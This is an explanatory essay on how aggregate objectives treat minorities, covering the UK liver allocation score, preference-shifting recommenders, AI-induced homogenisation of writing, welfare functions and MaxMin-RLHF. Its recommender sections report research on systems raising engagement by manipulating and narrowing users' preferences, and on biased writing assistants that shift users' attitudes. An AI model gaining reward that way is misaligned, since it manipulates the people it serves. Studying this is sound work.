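Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that patients survived longer after joining the list. Survival after the operation did not get worse. The 90-month review gives the longer record for adults, leaving out the most urgent cases:

| Joined the list in | Transplant within a year | Still listed after a year | Died or became too ill within a year | Died or became too ill within two years |
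|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 19% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 14% | 11% | not given |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 16% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 19% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 25% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 26% | 8% | 13% (first half-year) |

The early results were impressive. Even recently, when a smaller share of patients has had a transplant within a year, fewer have died or become too ill in that time than before the scheme. We would expect this if livers were going to the people most likely to die soon. But the advantage almost disappears when patients are followed for two years, which suggests the scheme now postpones some of these losses rather than preventing them. The table compares different years, and the pandemic interrupted the scheme in 2020, so we can't use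 it to isolate the effect of the score.

### Why older patients scored higher

In 2024, researchers in Edinburgh published a study of how the score affects patients of different ages. They combined representative synthetic data with the ages and blood results of people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish transplant unit had assessed since 2002. Of 2,093 patients, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the list. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 on any of three standard measures. On UKELD, the British measure, the median was 56 in both groups. Yet the older group's median benefit score was 1,317, compared with 706 for the younger group.

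The study's median survival predictions show where the gap came from:

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 | +26 |
| Predicted days alive without one | 263 | 861 | −598 |
| Difference | 1,336 | 712 | +624 |

(The differences don't quite match the median scores, because subtracting one median from another doesn't usually give the median difference.) About 96 per cent of the gap comes from the second row. The model predicts that both groups will do equally well after a transplant, but that older patients will die much sooner without one. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely even with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger ones needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not prioritise patients by age.

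A 65-year-old may be less able to survive an infection than a 35-year-old with the same blood results, so equal results don't prove equal danger. The Edinburgh researchers noted that death rates evened out across the age range after the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients. Older patients had apparently been at a disadvantage before, and an accurate score should reflect that.

The predicted gap may still be too large. If the risk of death were constant, someone expected to live 263 days would have a 29 per cent chance of dying within three months. Among all adults who joined the national list in the three years to December 2017, only 5 or 6 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within three months. Roughly a third of patients were 60 or over, so even if everyone who died or became too ill had been in that age group, its rate would have been below 20 per cent.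 This check is crude, because transplants had removed many of the sickest people from the list and the Edinburgh patients were not a sample of the people on it.

Younger patients are a minority on the waiting list, but they are not outliers in every sense. The median age at registration is 55 and a quarter of patients are 46 or younger, so perhaps a third are under 50. About as many are over 60. The score does not measure how unusual a patient is, and it moved livers from one of these large minorities to the other.

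### What a longer horizon would change

With a transplant, both groups' predicted survival is close to the ceiling of 1,826 days, or five years. The model counts the same survival for a 30-year-old who will live to 70 and a 65-year-old who will live to 71, because both survive the full five years. In *NLOS Review*, seven patient groups including PSC Support (2025) attributed the cut-off to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began, and argued that this limit underestimates the benefit for younger people.

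We can use the Edinburgh figures to estimate how much longer younger patients would have to live to reverse the order. Suppose that four-fifths of each group are alive five years after a transplant, and that nobody survives five years without one. Older patients lead by 624 days at that point, so to catch up, the younger survivors need to outlive the older ones by an average of 624/0.8 = 780 days, or just over two years. If a sixth of the younger patients would have survived five years without a transplant and then lived another three, the figure rises to about 2.8 years. A typical 40-year-old survivor would probably outlive a typical 65-year-old by more than that.

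Measured results over a longer period are less favourable to the young than this suggests. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had transplants with patients who did not:

| Age at transplant | Years alive with a transplant | Years alive without one | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 12.57 | 7.64 | 4.93 |
| 30–49 | 12.24 | 5.81 | 6.43 |
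| 50–69 | 11.11 | 4.81 | 6.30 |
| 70 and over | 6.49 | 2.82 | 3.67 |

Older patients no longer gain the most, but people in their thirties and forties gain only about seven weeks more than people aged 50 to 69, and the youngest adults gain less than either group. These figures also have a cut-off, though a later one, so they still leave out decades that a 25-year-old might live. The patients in each row were not necessarily equally ill, and doctors did not choose transplant recipients at random.

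Counting whole lifetimes would disadvantage other patients. A 70-year-old would rank lower, and so would a younger person with a second life-shortening illness, because each can gain fewer years. Predictions for 30 years ahead would also depend on data from patients treated with the surgery and drugs of 30 years ago.

### Patients the data described badly

Predicting survival without a transplant is difficult even over five years, because few people wait that long. Doctors used to give livers mainly to the sickest patients, who left the waiting-list records when they were most likely to die. A model that ignored this would overestimate everyone else's survival. NHS Blood and Transplant's methods paper *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) describes how statisticians corrected for this. They estimated each patient's chance of having had a transplant by a given day, then gave extra weight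 to patients who were still waiting despite having been likely to get one.

The correction can't make up for missing data in years for which hardly any patients remain. Records became sparse after two years, particularly for people with liver cancer, who have separate models, so a cancer that usually killed in the third or fourth year would look less dangerous than it was. The original models also treated all new patients as if they had registered in 2006, or in 2009 if they had cancer, although the choice of year greatly affected the predicted survival curve.

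By 2019 the scheme's monitors were worried about how few offers went to people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the main type of liver cancer on the list. In the three years before March 2017, 63 to 82 per cent of those registering each quarter had a transplant within a year. In 2020/21 this fell to between 46 and 65 per cent, and in one quarter 27 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant. The pandemic was partly responsible, but the transplant rate for people with chronic liver disease and no cancer fell less, to between 62 and 70 per cent.

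After 14 simulations, a working group chose a more recent reference period and a simulated baseline curve drawn partly from other registries. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022. Among cancer patients who registered in 2023/24, between 63 and 71 per cent had a transplant within a year. The update may have helped, but only about 160 such patients register each year, and the rate had started to recover before the update. The United States has had the opposite problem. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* reports that cancer patients there still do better than others on waiting times, transplant rates and deaths, and proposes a single benefit model for both groups.

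The working group also decided to include a factor in the updated models only if it was statistically significant. That avoids adding noise, but it works against rare individuals, because a trait can have a large effect and still fail the test if few patients have it. In the waiting-list model for people without cancer, based on 6,467 registrations, every factor except sex passed. In the cancer model, based on 1,387 registrations, five of 15 failed. Some of those five may not matter for cancer patients, but it is hard to tell from such a small sample.

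### Days alive and days worth having

Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) is a disease that inflames and scars the bile ducts. It accounted for 11 per cent of waiting-list registrations of patients without cancer between 2006 and 2016. Doctors often diagnose it in people in their twenties or thirties, so many of these patients lose out because of their age. They can also be very ill for years without being close to death, and the score does not account for that.

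One patient told the charities about waiting more than three years for a liver. By the second year this patient could no longer work and did little but nap on the sofa: "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned suicide while on the list. The charities chose these accounts to make a case, so we can't use them to judge how common such experiences are. They do show that a count of life-years omits quality of life. A day in constant pain adds as much to M1 as a day at work, so surviving miserably for a long time without a transplant lowers a patient's score.

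The scheme does make room for some people whom survival predictions describe badly. Patients with "variant syndromes", such as a liver disease that causes unbearable itching, are outside the score. A random draw sends one eligible liver in ten to this group, which makes up about 8 per cent of adult registrations. PSC patients have had a less formal route to a transplant through the livers that centres allocate themselves. In *NLOS*, its response to the official review, the charity PSC Support calls these livers a "lifeline" and asks centres to keep their discretion until a new system has proved fair.

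### The sum, the cut-off or the data?

The cut-off seems to be the main reason younger patients were disadvantaged. If we keep the sum and count more years, the older group's lead shrinks or reverses. If we keep the cut-off and correct the data, the lead may shrink but probably wouldn't disappear, since older patients do seem to die sooner while waiting. Poor data better explains the trouble with cancer patients. Neither the cut-off nor the data explains the PSC patients' complaint about quality of life, because even a perfect forecast of survival would leave out their pain. In each case the system under-recorded a patient's interest, so these are mostly failures of measurement.

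Adding up benefits is still part of the problem. Suppose one liver arrives today and another in a year. An older patient will die within nine months without a transplant, while a younger one can safely wait. Giving today's liver to the older patient saves both, however many years of survival we count. But if another urgent patient joins the list before the second liver arrives, the younger one has to wait again. This can continue until the younger patient becomes dangerously ill, because a total gives no weight to taking turns.

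### What the review recommended

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme after several years of such complaints. PSC Support's response describes the recommendations in a draft from September 2025:

- Replace the benefit score with a score based on need, which would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD.
- Stop using age as an unadjusted variable.
- Bring cancer and variant syndromes into a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.
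- Introduce an appeals process for patients' priority immediately. (A National Appeals Panel already considers exceptional cases for transplantation.)
- Give patients and doctors a tool for calculating scores.

The draft conceded that there are few validated ways to measure quality of life for this purpose. It also found that some changes agreed earlier had not been made. According to PSC Support, they had been outstanding for more than five years. Better access to scores would help patients notice mistakes. In September 2019 an untested software change altered the number of patients in the ranking, and it took eight days to remove.

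Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that by December 2025 the committee had finished and Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford were leading implementation. Rowe, a doctor in Leeds, co-wrote the Edinburgh study. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in 2026, still describes the benefit score as the method in use, and NHS Blood and Transplant does not appear to have announced a replacement formula by late 2026.

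Allocating livers by need instead of benefit would not by itself help younger patients much, because nearly all of the age gap in the Edinburgh study came from predicted survival without a transplant, which is also the usual measure of need. The recommendation to ignore age would help them more. But if a 65-year-old really is more likely to die waiting than a 35-year-old with the same blood results, a score that ignores age will send some livers to people who could have waited, and more older patients will die on the list.

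## Could a system raise its score by making people more alike?

The liver scheme's score takes the waiting list as given, but many systems influence whom they serve and what those people want, which gives them another way to score well. A radio station can raise its average listener rating by playing better music. The rating also goes up if the listeners who dislike the music switch off, if they come to like it, or if they hear so little other music that their tastes narrow.

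### An average rises when the worst-served leave

A meal-delivery service has 90 customers who score it 8 out of 10, and ten customers with unusual diets who score it 2. The average is 7.4. If the ten cancel, the average rises to 8, although no meal has improved. In general, when a person with utility u leaves a group of n people whose average is m, the new average is

m + (m − u)/(n − 1)

so the average rises whenever the person who leaves was below it. The total changes by −u, and here it falls from 740 to 720.

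In population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, average utilitarianism faces a standard objection. If only the average matters, the world improves when someone with a happy but slightly below-average life dies painlessly and nobody else is affected. Total utilitarianism avoids this result because every life worth living adds to the total. But it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

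A company can avoid both problems by fixing the population in advance and scoring the same 100 people, wherever they now eat. If the ten who cancelled eat corner-shop meals that they score at 1, the average over all 100 falls to 7.3. If they find a specialist caterer that they score at 9, it rises to 8.1. The average over current customers alone is 8 in both cases, so it can't show whether leaving was good for the ten.

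### How retraining can drive a group away

Exit does more damage when a service learns from the people who stay. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service that retrains on its current users in every round. If λₖ is the number of users from group k, then

next round's λₖ = λₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν is the share of users who stay at that level of loss, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. If the share who leave equals the error rate, a group with 1,000 newcomers a round settles at 10,000 users when the error rate is 10 per cent, but at only 2,000 when it is 50 per cent. The smaller group then has less weight in the next round of training, which can raise its error rate again.

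Groups that start out equal can also become unequal. In one of the paper's examples, a model must pick one number for two groups that want different numbers. An app might similarly play background music at one volume for everybody, when half the listeners want it one notch below the middle and half want it one notch above. The loss is the squared distance from what a listener wants, so training sets the volume at the average of what they all want.

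| Share who want it louder | Loss for them | Loss for the others | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |

Hashimoto and colleagues set the share of users who stay at e^(−loss), which is 37 per cent when the groups are equal. If the louder group grows by chance to 55 per cent of users, 44 per cent of its members stay, compared with 30 per cent of the others. After the next round it makes up about 55.5 per cent of users, even though the newcomers are evenly split, and its share keeps growing. The average loss falls throughout, so the app appears to improve as the people who want quiet leave.

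Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on people. They trained text-prediction systems on tweets with different mixtures of African-American English and standard American English, and had 1,000 online workers copy out tweets with the systems' help. Each worker then said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate many rounds of retraining. With ordinary training, about 70 per cent of the African-American English group stayed each round. A method that gives more weight to badly served users raised this to 85 per cent, though the other group did slightly worse. With a steady flow of newcomers, that difference would double the African-American English group's eventual size.

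This is evidence that poor service could drive a minority away, but not that it has done so. The workers may not have spoken the dialect they typed, and people who say they would leave a service might not actually leave.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) adds that common fairness rules can make the shrinkage worse. If users leave because of errors, a rule that equalises the groups' losses keeps each group's size proportional to its number of newcomers, but other rules may not. For example, a lender could approve the same share of applicants from every group and still lose one group faster because it refuses more of that group's creditworthy applicants.

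### Recommenders that change what people want

A service can also change the users it keeps. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict.

A recommender that learns only from the next click gains nothing by making people more predictable later, so this incentive usually stays hidden. Krueger and colleagues show how easily a change in training can reveal it. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its own future self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A program that learns only from the current round's reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learning programs didn't. The researchers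 then added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate were also receiving the rewards of their earlier cooperation, so they were less likely to be replaced. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though the researchers hadn't changed the reward.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing an article made a user more interested in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Within a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left. Population-based training sped up this narrowing and changed users' interests more. The researchers had built the causes of the narrowing into the simulation, but they found that changing the training method can increase it even when the goal stays the same.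 They also tried rotating the recommenders between different sets of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated recommenders that plan ahead. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and users drift towards preferences that they expect the available content to satisfy. In some parts of the circle people choose less randomly, which makes them easier to please. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one that maximised engagement over the whole interaction, and valued the items that users chose in three ways:

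| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Far-sighted with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The preferences they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The preferences they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender moved users into one small region of the circle and got the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing had no value by the standards they had started with. The penalised version's objective included all three rows, and it gave up some engagement to keep people closer to where they would have been anyway.

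Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the system would benefit from manipulation, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. Their users all began with similar preferences. The simulation therefore shows that a crowd can be easier to satisfy when its preferences move elsewhere on the circle, but it is weaker evidence about whether a varied population would converge.

It is also hard to say which changes of preference are bad. If a recommender introduces someone to chess, judging the result by their old tastes would count a welcome discovery as a loss, but judging it by their new tastes would reward a system for making people easy to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences an AI can influence. Each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

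### What happens on real platforms

A field experiment on the social network X shows that a feed can change people's attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the 1,206 who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events, and 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the activist accounts it had led them to. This may explain why an earlier study found no effect on political attitudes when it switched off the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election.

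However, a shift in the average does not by itself make people more alike. If everyone moves 0.12 standard deviations in the same direction, they differ from one another as much as before. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in party allegiance or in hostility between the parties. The effect on views of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump seemed to be concentrated among his more loyal supporters, which would push people further apart. The experiment also does not suggest that X's algorithm promotes conservative posts because conservatives are easier to please.

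Other studies have found less. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube. They showed people more partisan video recommendations and detected no polarising effect. The experiments tested short exposure and whether people moved apart, so they don't rule out slow convergence.

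*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment that comes closer to the simulated feedback loop. During a temporary campaign meant to promote social good, users behaved differently and the recommender learned from their behaviour. Users remained more engaged after the campaign ended, but the recommender may just have learned what they already liked. These field studies make parts of the simulated process plausible, but none shows a recommender gaining engagement by making its users more alike.

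### Do language models make people write alike?

There is better evidence that language models make people's writing more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimates that help from AI lowers the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. The estimate combines only six effect sizes, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two preregistered trials. In the first, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the second, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a camera. Half of each group could use an AI assistant freely. The researchers also promised half the writers a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality. They then used seven text-comparison models to measure how similar the texts in each group were. The assisted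 texts were significantly more alike than the unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons.

The assistant's first drafts were on average 43 per cent more alike than the texts people handed in, and many of its stories began with someone waking up. People restored much of the variety by editing. In the second trial, assisted writers with a bonus for originality produced significantly more diverse texts than those with a bonus for quality on six of the seven measures, although their texts were still less diverse than those of people writing alone. The first trial found no significant effect of this kind. In that trial, the texts of people who kept little of the AI's writing were about as varied as those of unaided writers. Jo and Raghavan did not assign people to keep more or less of it, so this comparison might partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

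In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a language model. The share of essays that took no side was 69 per cent higher among people who let the model write much of the text than among those who had no model. Light users resembled the group without a model. But people chose how much to use the model, and those with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

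The researchers' second experiment avoids that problem. They took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, along with expert comments and the students' own revisions. They then had three language models revise the same drafts. The students made small changes in varied directions, while all three models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction. The models sometimes altered an essay's conclusion when asked only to correct its grammar.

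Using models from several companies may not restore that variety. On one reading task, *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that models agreed with one another several times more than with human readers.

Some of this uniformity seems to come from training on pooled feedback. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which RLHF made models' answers less varied and concentrated them on a few options in opinion surveys. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote essays with a feedback-trained model produced less varied work, while those who used GPT-3, which lacked that training, did not. I think this is the clearest link between an aggregate objective and people becoming more alike, though the objective did not have to aim at uniformity to have this effect.

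User satisfaction would be a poor warning sign that people's work is becoming more alike. Heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result as people who had written alone. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found that a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar. A model can therefore benefit every writer while making the collection as a whole worse for readers.

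Models can shift people's opinions as well as their writing. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, using an autocomplete tool that the researchers had deliberately biased. In a survey afterwards, their stated attitudes had moved towards the tool's position. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model could sway a whole population. That would require many people to use models with the same bias. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. Less confident people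 don't necessarily agree with each other more, but they may resist the majority less.

### Acting on what people would want on reflection

One response to a system that can shape people's present preferences is to have it aim for what they would want on reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes an AI that predicts what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

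The AI would weigh the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as how many people held them. Yudkowsky suggested that a mild, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. He also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to steer the world towards a particular outcome. If nine-tenths of people would, on reflection, mildly like everyone to speak the same language, but the other tenth would still strongly object, the AI would probably leave languages alone.

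Some disagreements would disappear in the idealisation because they depend on a mistake, which may be the majority's. If one chemist knows that a popular pesticide is dangerous, everyone else would agree with the chemist once their wishes were extrapolated with full knowledge. Other disagreements would last because people value different things. In those cases the AI would do nothing, which protects dissenters from being steered but is less useful to someone who needs a change. If the bus already takes the direct route and its riders would still be divided after reflection, Nadia gets no ramp. A lone dissenter among 8 billion people would have little protection even from steering, because one person's objection would barely reduce the overall agreement.

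How much dissent lasts also depends on how the AI idealises people. If the AI predicts what people would want after growing up further together, they have more chances to influence one another and could reach an agreement that none of them would have reached alone. A different sequence of conversations might lead to a different agreement. Yudkowsky recognised that such predictions could spread out over many outcomes, and wanted the AI to be more cautious when they did. But a developer who wanted a more active AI could choose an idealisation that leaves less disagreement. Dissenters would then drop out of the calculation even though nobody had persuaded them.

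### Mill on why everyone needs dissenters

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion harms the people who reject it as well as those who hold it. The opinion may be true, and people who suppress it assume they can't be wrong. It may be partly true and supply something the accepted view has missed. Even if it is false, people who never have to defend their own view forget the reasons for it and come to hold it as "a dead dogma". Mill made a similar case for unusual ways of living, which he called "experiments of living", arguing that other people can see how they turn out.

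Mill was a utilitarian, and he thought that a proper account of the general welfare would include what dissenters contribute. Suppose an engineer in a town of 10,000 people keeps insisting that the water is unsafe, and the annoyance lowers each resident's welfare by 0.01 units, or 100 in total. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the engineer is right, and heeding the warning would then save each resident 5 units, letting the engineer speak has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 10,000 × 5 = 500. A planner who maximises long-run welfare would therefore accept the annoyance, while a system that maximises this month's satisfaction would count only the loss of 100.

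But if the engineer has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, the expected benefit is 50 and silence scores higher. Mill would answer that we judge that chance badly, especially if we have stopped listening to the argument. A far-sighted objective would also have to count the harm that a few unusual people might do, which is the basis of the case for preventive surveillance.

Mill's argument does more for dissenters than for outliers. The engineer's warning could help the whole town, but the commuters may have nothing to learn from Nadia's need for a ramp. If so, counting the social value of dissent adds nothing to the benefits on her side.

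## Which objectives protect minorities, and what do they cost?

Nadia's need for a ramp matters whether or not the commuters could learn anything from it. A planner who wants to protect people like her for their own sake can give more weight in the sum to people who have little, guarantee everyone a minimum, or give each group a share of the decisions. Each of these can lower total welfare.

### Five welfare functions and three policies

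Suppose ten people have to live under the same policy. Policy P gives nine of them a utility of 10 and the tenth a utility of 1. Policy Q gives everyone 8. Policy R gives nine people 9 and the tenth 5. A planner could choose between them with any of these welfare functions:

- The sum adds up everyone's utility.
- A prioritarian sum first transforms each utility so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. With square roots, raising a person from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising a person from 4 to 9.
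- The Nash product multiplies the utilities together. Doubling anyone's utility doubles the product, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 5 to 10.
- Maximin looks only at the lowest utility.
- A sum with a floor picks the highest total among the policies that give everyone some minimum, which is 4 in this example.

| | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 91 | 80 | 86 | P |
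| Sum of square roots | 29.5 | 28.3 | 29.2 | P |
| Nash product (billions) | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.94 | R |
| Lowest utility | 1 | 8 | 5 | Q |
| Sum with a floor of 4 | ruled out | 80 | 86 | R |

Taking square roots gives the tenth person more weight, but not enough to change the result. Choosing R instead of P lowers the total from 91 units to 86, a loss of 5.5 per cent, and choosing Q lowers it by 12 per cent. Economists call this relative loss the price of fairness.

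One formula covers most of these rules. *Who Should We Listen to More?* scores an outcome as Σ wᵢuᵢ^ρ/ρ, replacing uᵢ^ρ/ρ with log uᵢ when ρ is 0. Setting ρ to 1 gives the sum, ½ gives square roots, and 0 gives the same ranking as the Nash product. If ρ is negative enough, the formula gives the same result as maximin. In the ten-person example, P scores highest when ρ is above about 0.38, R when ρ is between about −2.6 and 0.38, and Q when ρ is below about −2.6.

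In that paper, a person's utility is how accurately the training labels represent their preferences. The paper proves that maximising the average can leave one group's needs unmet even when the budget could have met everyone's. In tests on simulated people, the researchers set ρ to −5 and gave a chosen group double weight. They compared a model trained only on AI-generated labels with one trained only on true labels. With these settings, using true labels for a fifth of the comparisons closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap between the two models in how well they predicted preferences.

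The number of people on the other side still matters for most of these rules. Moving from P to R costs each of the others 1 unit and gains the tenth person 4. If there were more than nine others, a planner would eventually go back to P:

| Rule | Others needed for P to beat R |
|---|---|
| Sum | 5 |
| Sum of square roots | 8 |
| Nash product | 16 |
| Formula with ρ = −1 | 73 |
| Maximin, or a floor of 4 | no number is enough |

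The Nash product therefore protects this person in a small office but not in a city. It would protect someone in a city only if the alternative left them with almost nothing, because a utility of zero makes the whole product zero.

All the rules except the plain sum also depend on how well off people are to begin with. If the tenth person were 10 units better off under every policy, they would have just as much at stake, but the Nash product, maximin and the sum with a floor would all switch to P. These rules protect people who are badly off, but give no extra protection to someone who is unusual but comfortable.

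### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training weights each group by its share of the examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies maximin to groups. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) writes its goal as

minimise over f the maximum over λ of Σ λₖLₖ(f)

where f is the model, Lₖ is group k's average loss, and the weights λₖ are not negative and add up to 1. The weights that make this sum largest are all on the group with the highest loss, so the model has to lower that group's loss.

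In practice the weights change gradually, as *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes:

1. The developer sorts the training examples into groups and gives each group a starting weight.
2. The program measures each group's current loss.
3. It multiplies each group's weight by e^(ηLₖ), where η sets the speed, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
4. It adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss, then returns to step 2.

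In the tax-office example, the model misread 80 per cent of the digits from people with unusual handwriting and 1.2 per cent of everyone else's. Suppose both groups start with equal weight, η is 1 and the error rate stands in for the loss. The unusual writers' weight rises from 50 to 69 per cent after one round, and to 83 per cent after two if the model has not yet improved. It keeps rising until the model's error rate is the same for both groups.

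Maximizing the worse-off group's accuracy takes little accuracy from other writers if the model can learn both kinds of handwriting. The loss is large when the same input calls for different answers, such as a stroke that means a 1 for one writer in a hundred and a 7 for everyone else. If nothing on the form identifies the writer, the model has to guess each digit half the time, which raises the rare writer's accuracy on these strokes from 0 to 50 per cent and lowers everyone else's from 100 to 50.

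A second problem is that a model can memorise a small group's examples without learning anything that generalises, so *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that a low training loss for a minority doesn't guarantee accuracy on new cases. According to *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026), the group with the least data limits the theoretical guarantees. On small datasets, nearly all the weight can also end up on a single difficult group, and the CT paper adds a penalty to keep the weights closer to equal.

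Group DRO is still often better than ordinary training. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) found that ordinary training reached moderate average accuracy but close to zero accuracy on the worst-served group. Group DRO improved that group's accuracy but did not fully fix the problem.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to language models trained on human feedback. The method requires the number of groups in advance, but not which group each rater belongs to. It starts with one reward model per group, assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, and retrains each reward model on the comparisons of its assigned raters. It repeats the assignment and retraining until the assignments settle. It then finds the group whose reward model currently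 gives the language model the lowest reward, and trains the language model to do better for that group before checking again which group is lowest. The usual penalty keeps the language model close to the original.

The researchers first showed what a single pooled reward model does to a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes, and varied the groups' relative size:

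| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even at two to one, the pooled model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would.

With MaxMin-RLHF, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60 per cent by the minority's. Ordinary RLHF, trained on data with a 10 to 1 ratio of majority to minority, scored 55 and 45 per cent. MaxMin-RLHF therefore did better for both groups, but the minority's 15-point gain is probably inflated, because MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. Ordinary RLHF scored 56 and 52 per cent when the groups were equal, which suggests a gain of only eight points for the second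 group. In the paper's two other pairs of groups, the same comparison gives gains of two or three points. The test used 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The method also costs more to run. *MPO* (2025) reports that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

A more basic difficulty is deciding which group is worst off, since comparisons don't show how well off anyone is to begin with. A developer has to assume a zero point for each group's rewards, for instance by requiring every reward to be a weighted sum of the same known features.

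### When the minority has little data

A protective rule matters most when a badly served group is also a small part of the data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz found in *SharedRep-RLHF* (AAAI 2026) that MaxMin-RLHF does badly in this situation. They repeated one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, in which the majority wants positive film reviews and the minority wants short ones. The method brought the minority roughly level with the majority only when the minority made up about 20 per cent of the data, and the minority's score fell as that share shrank to 1 per cent.

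MaxMin-RLHF fails to protect small minorities because it learns each group's reward only from that group's comparisons. The error in such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if a minority supplies 100 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons, its error is about ten times what it would be with all 10,000. Training then optimizes strongly for an inaccurate estimate of the minority's preference.

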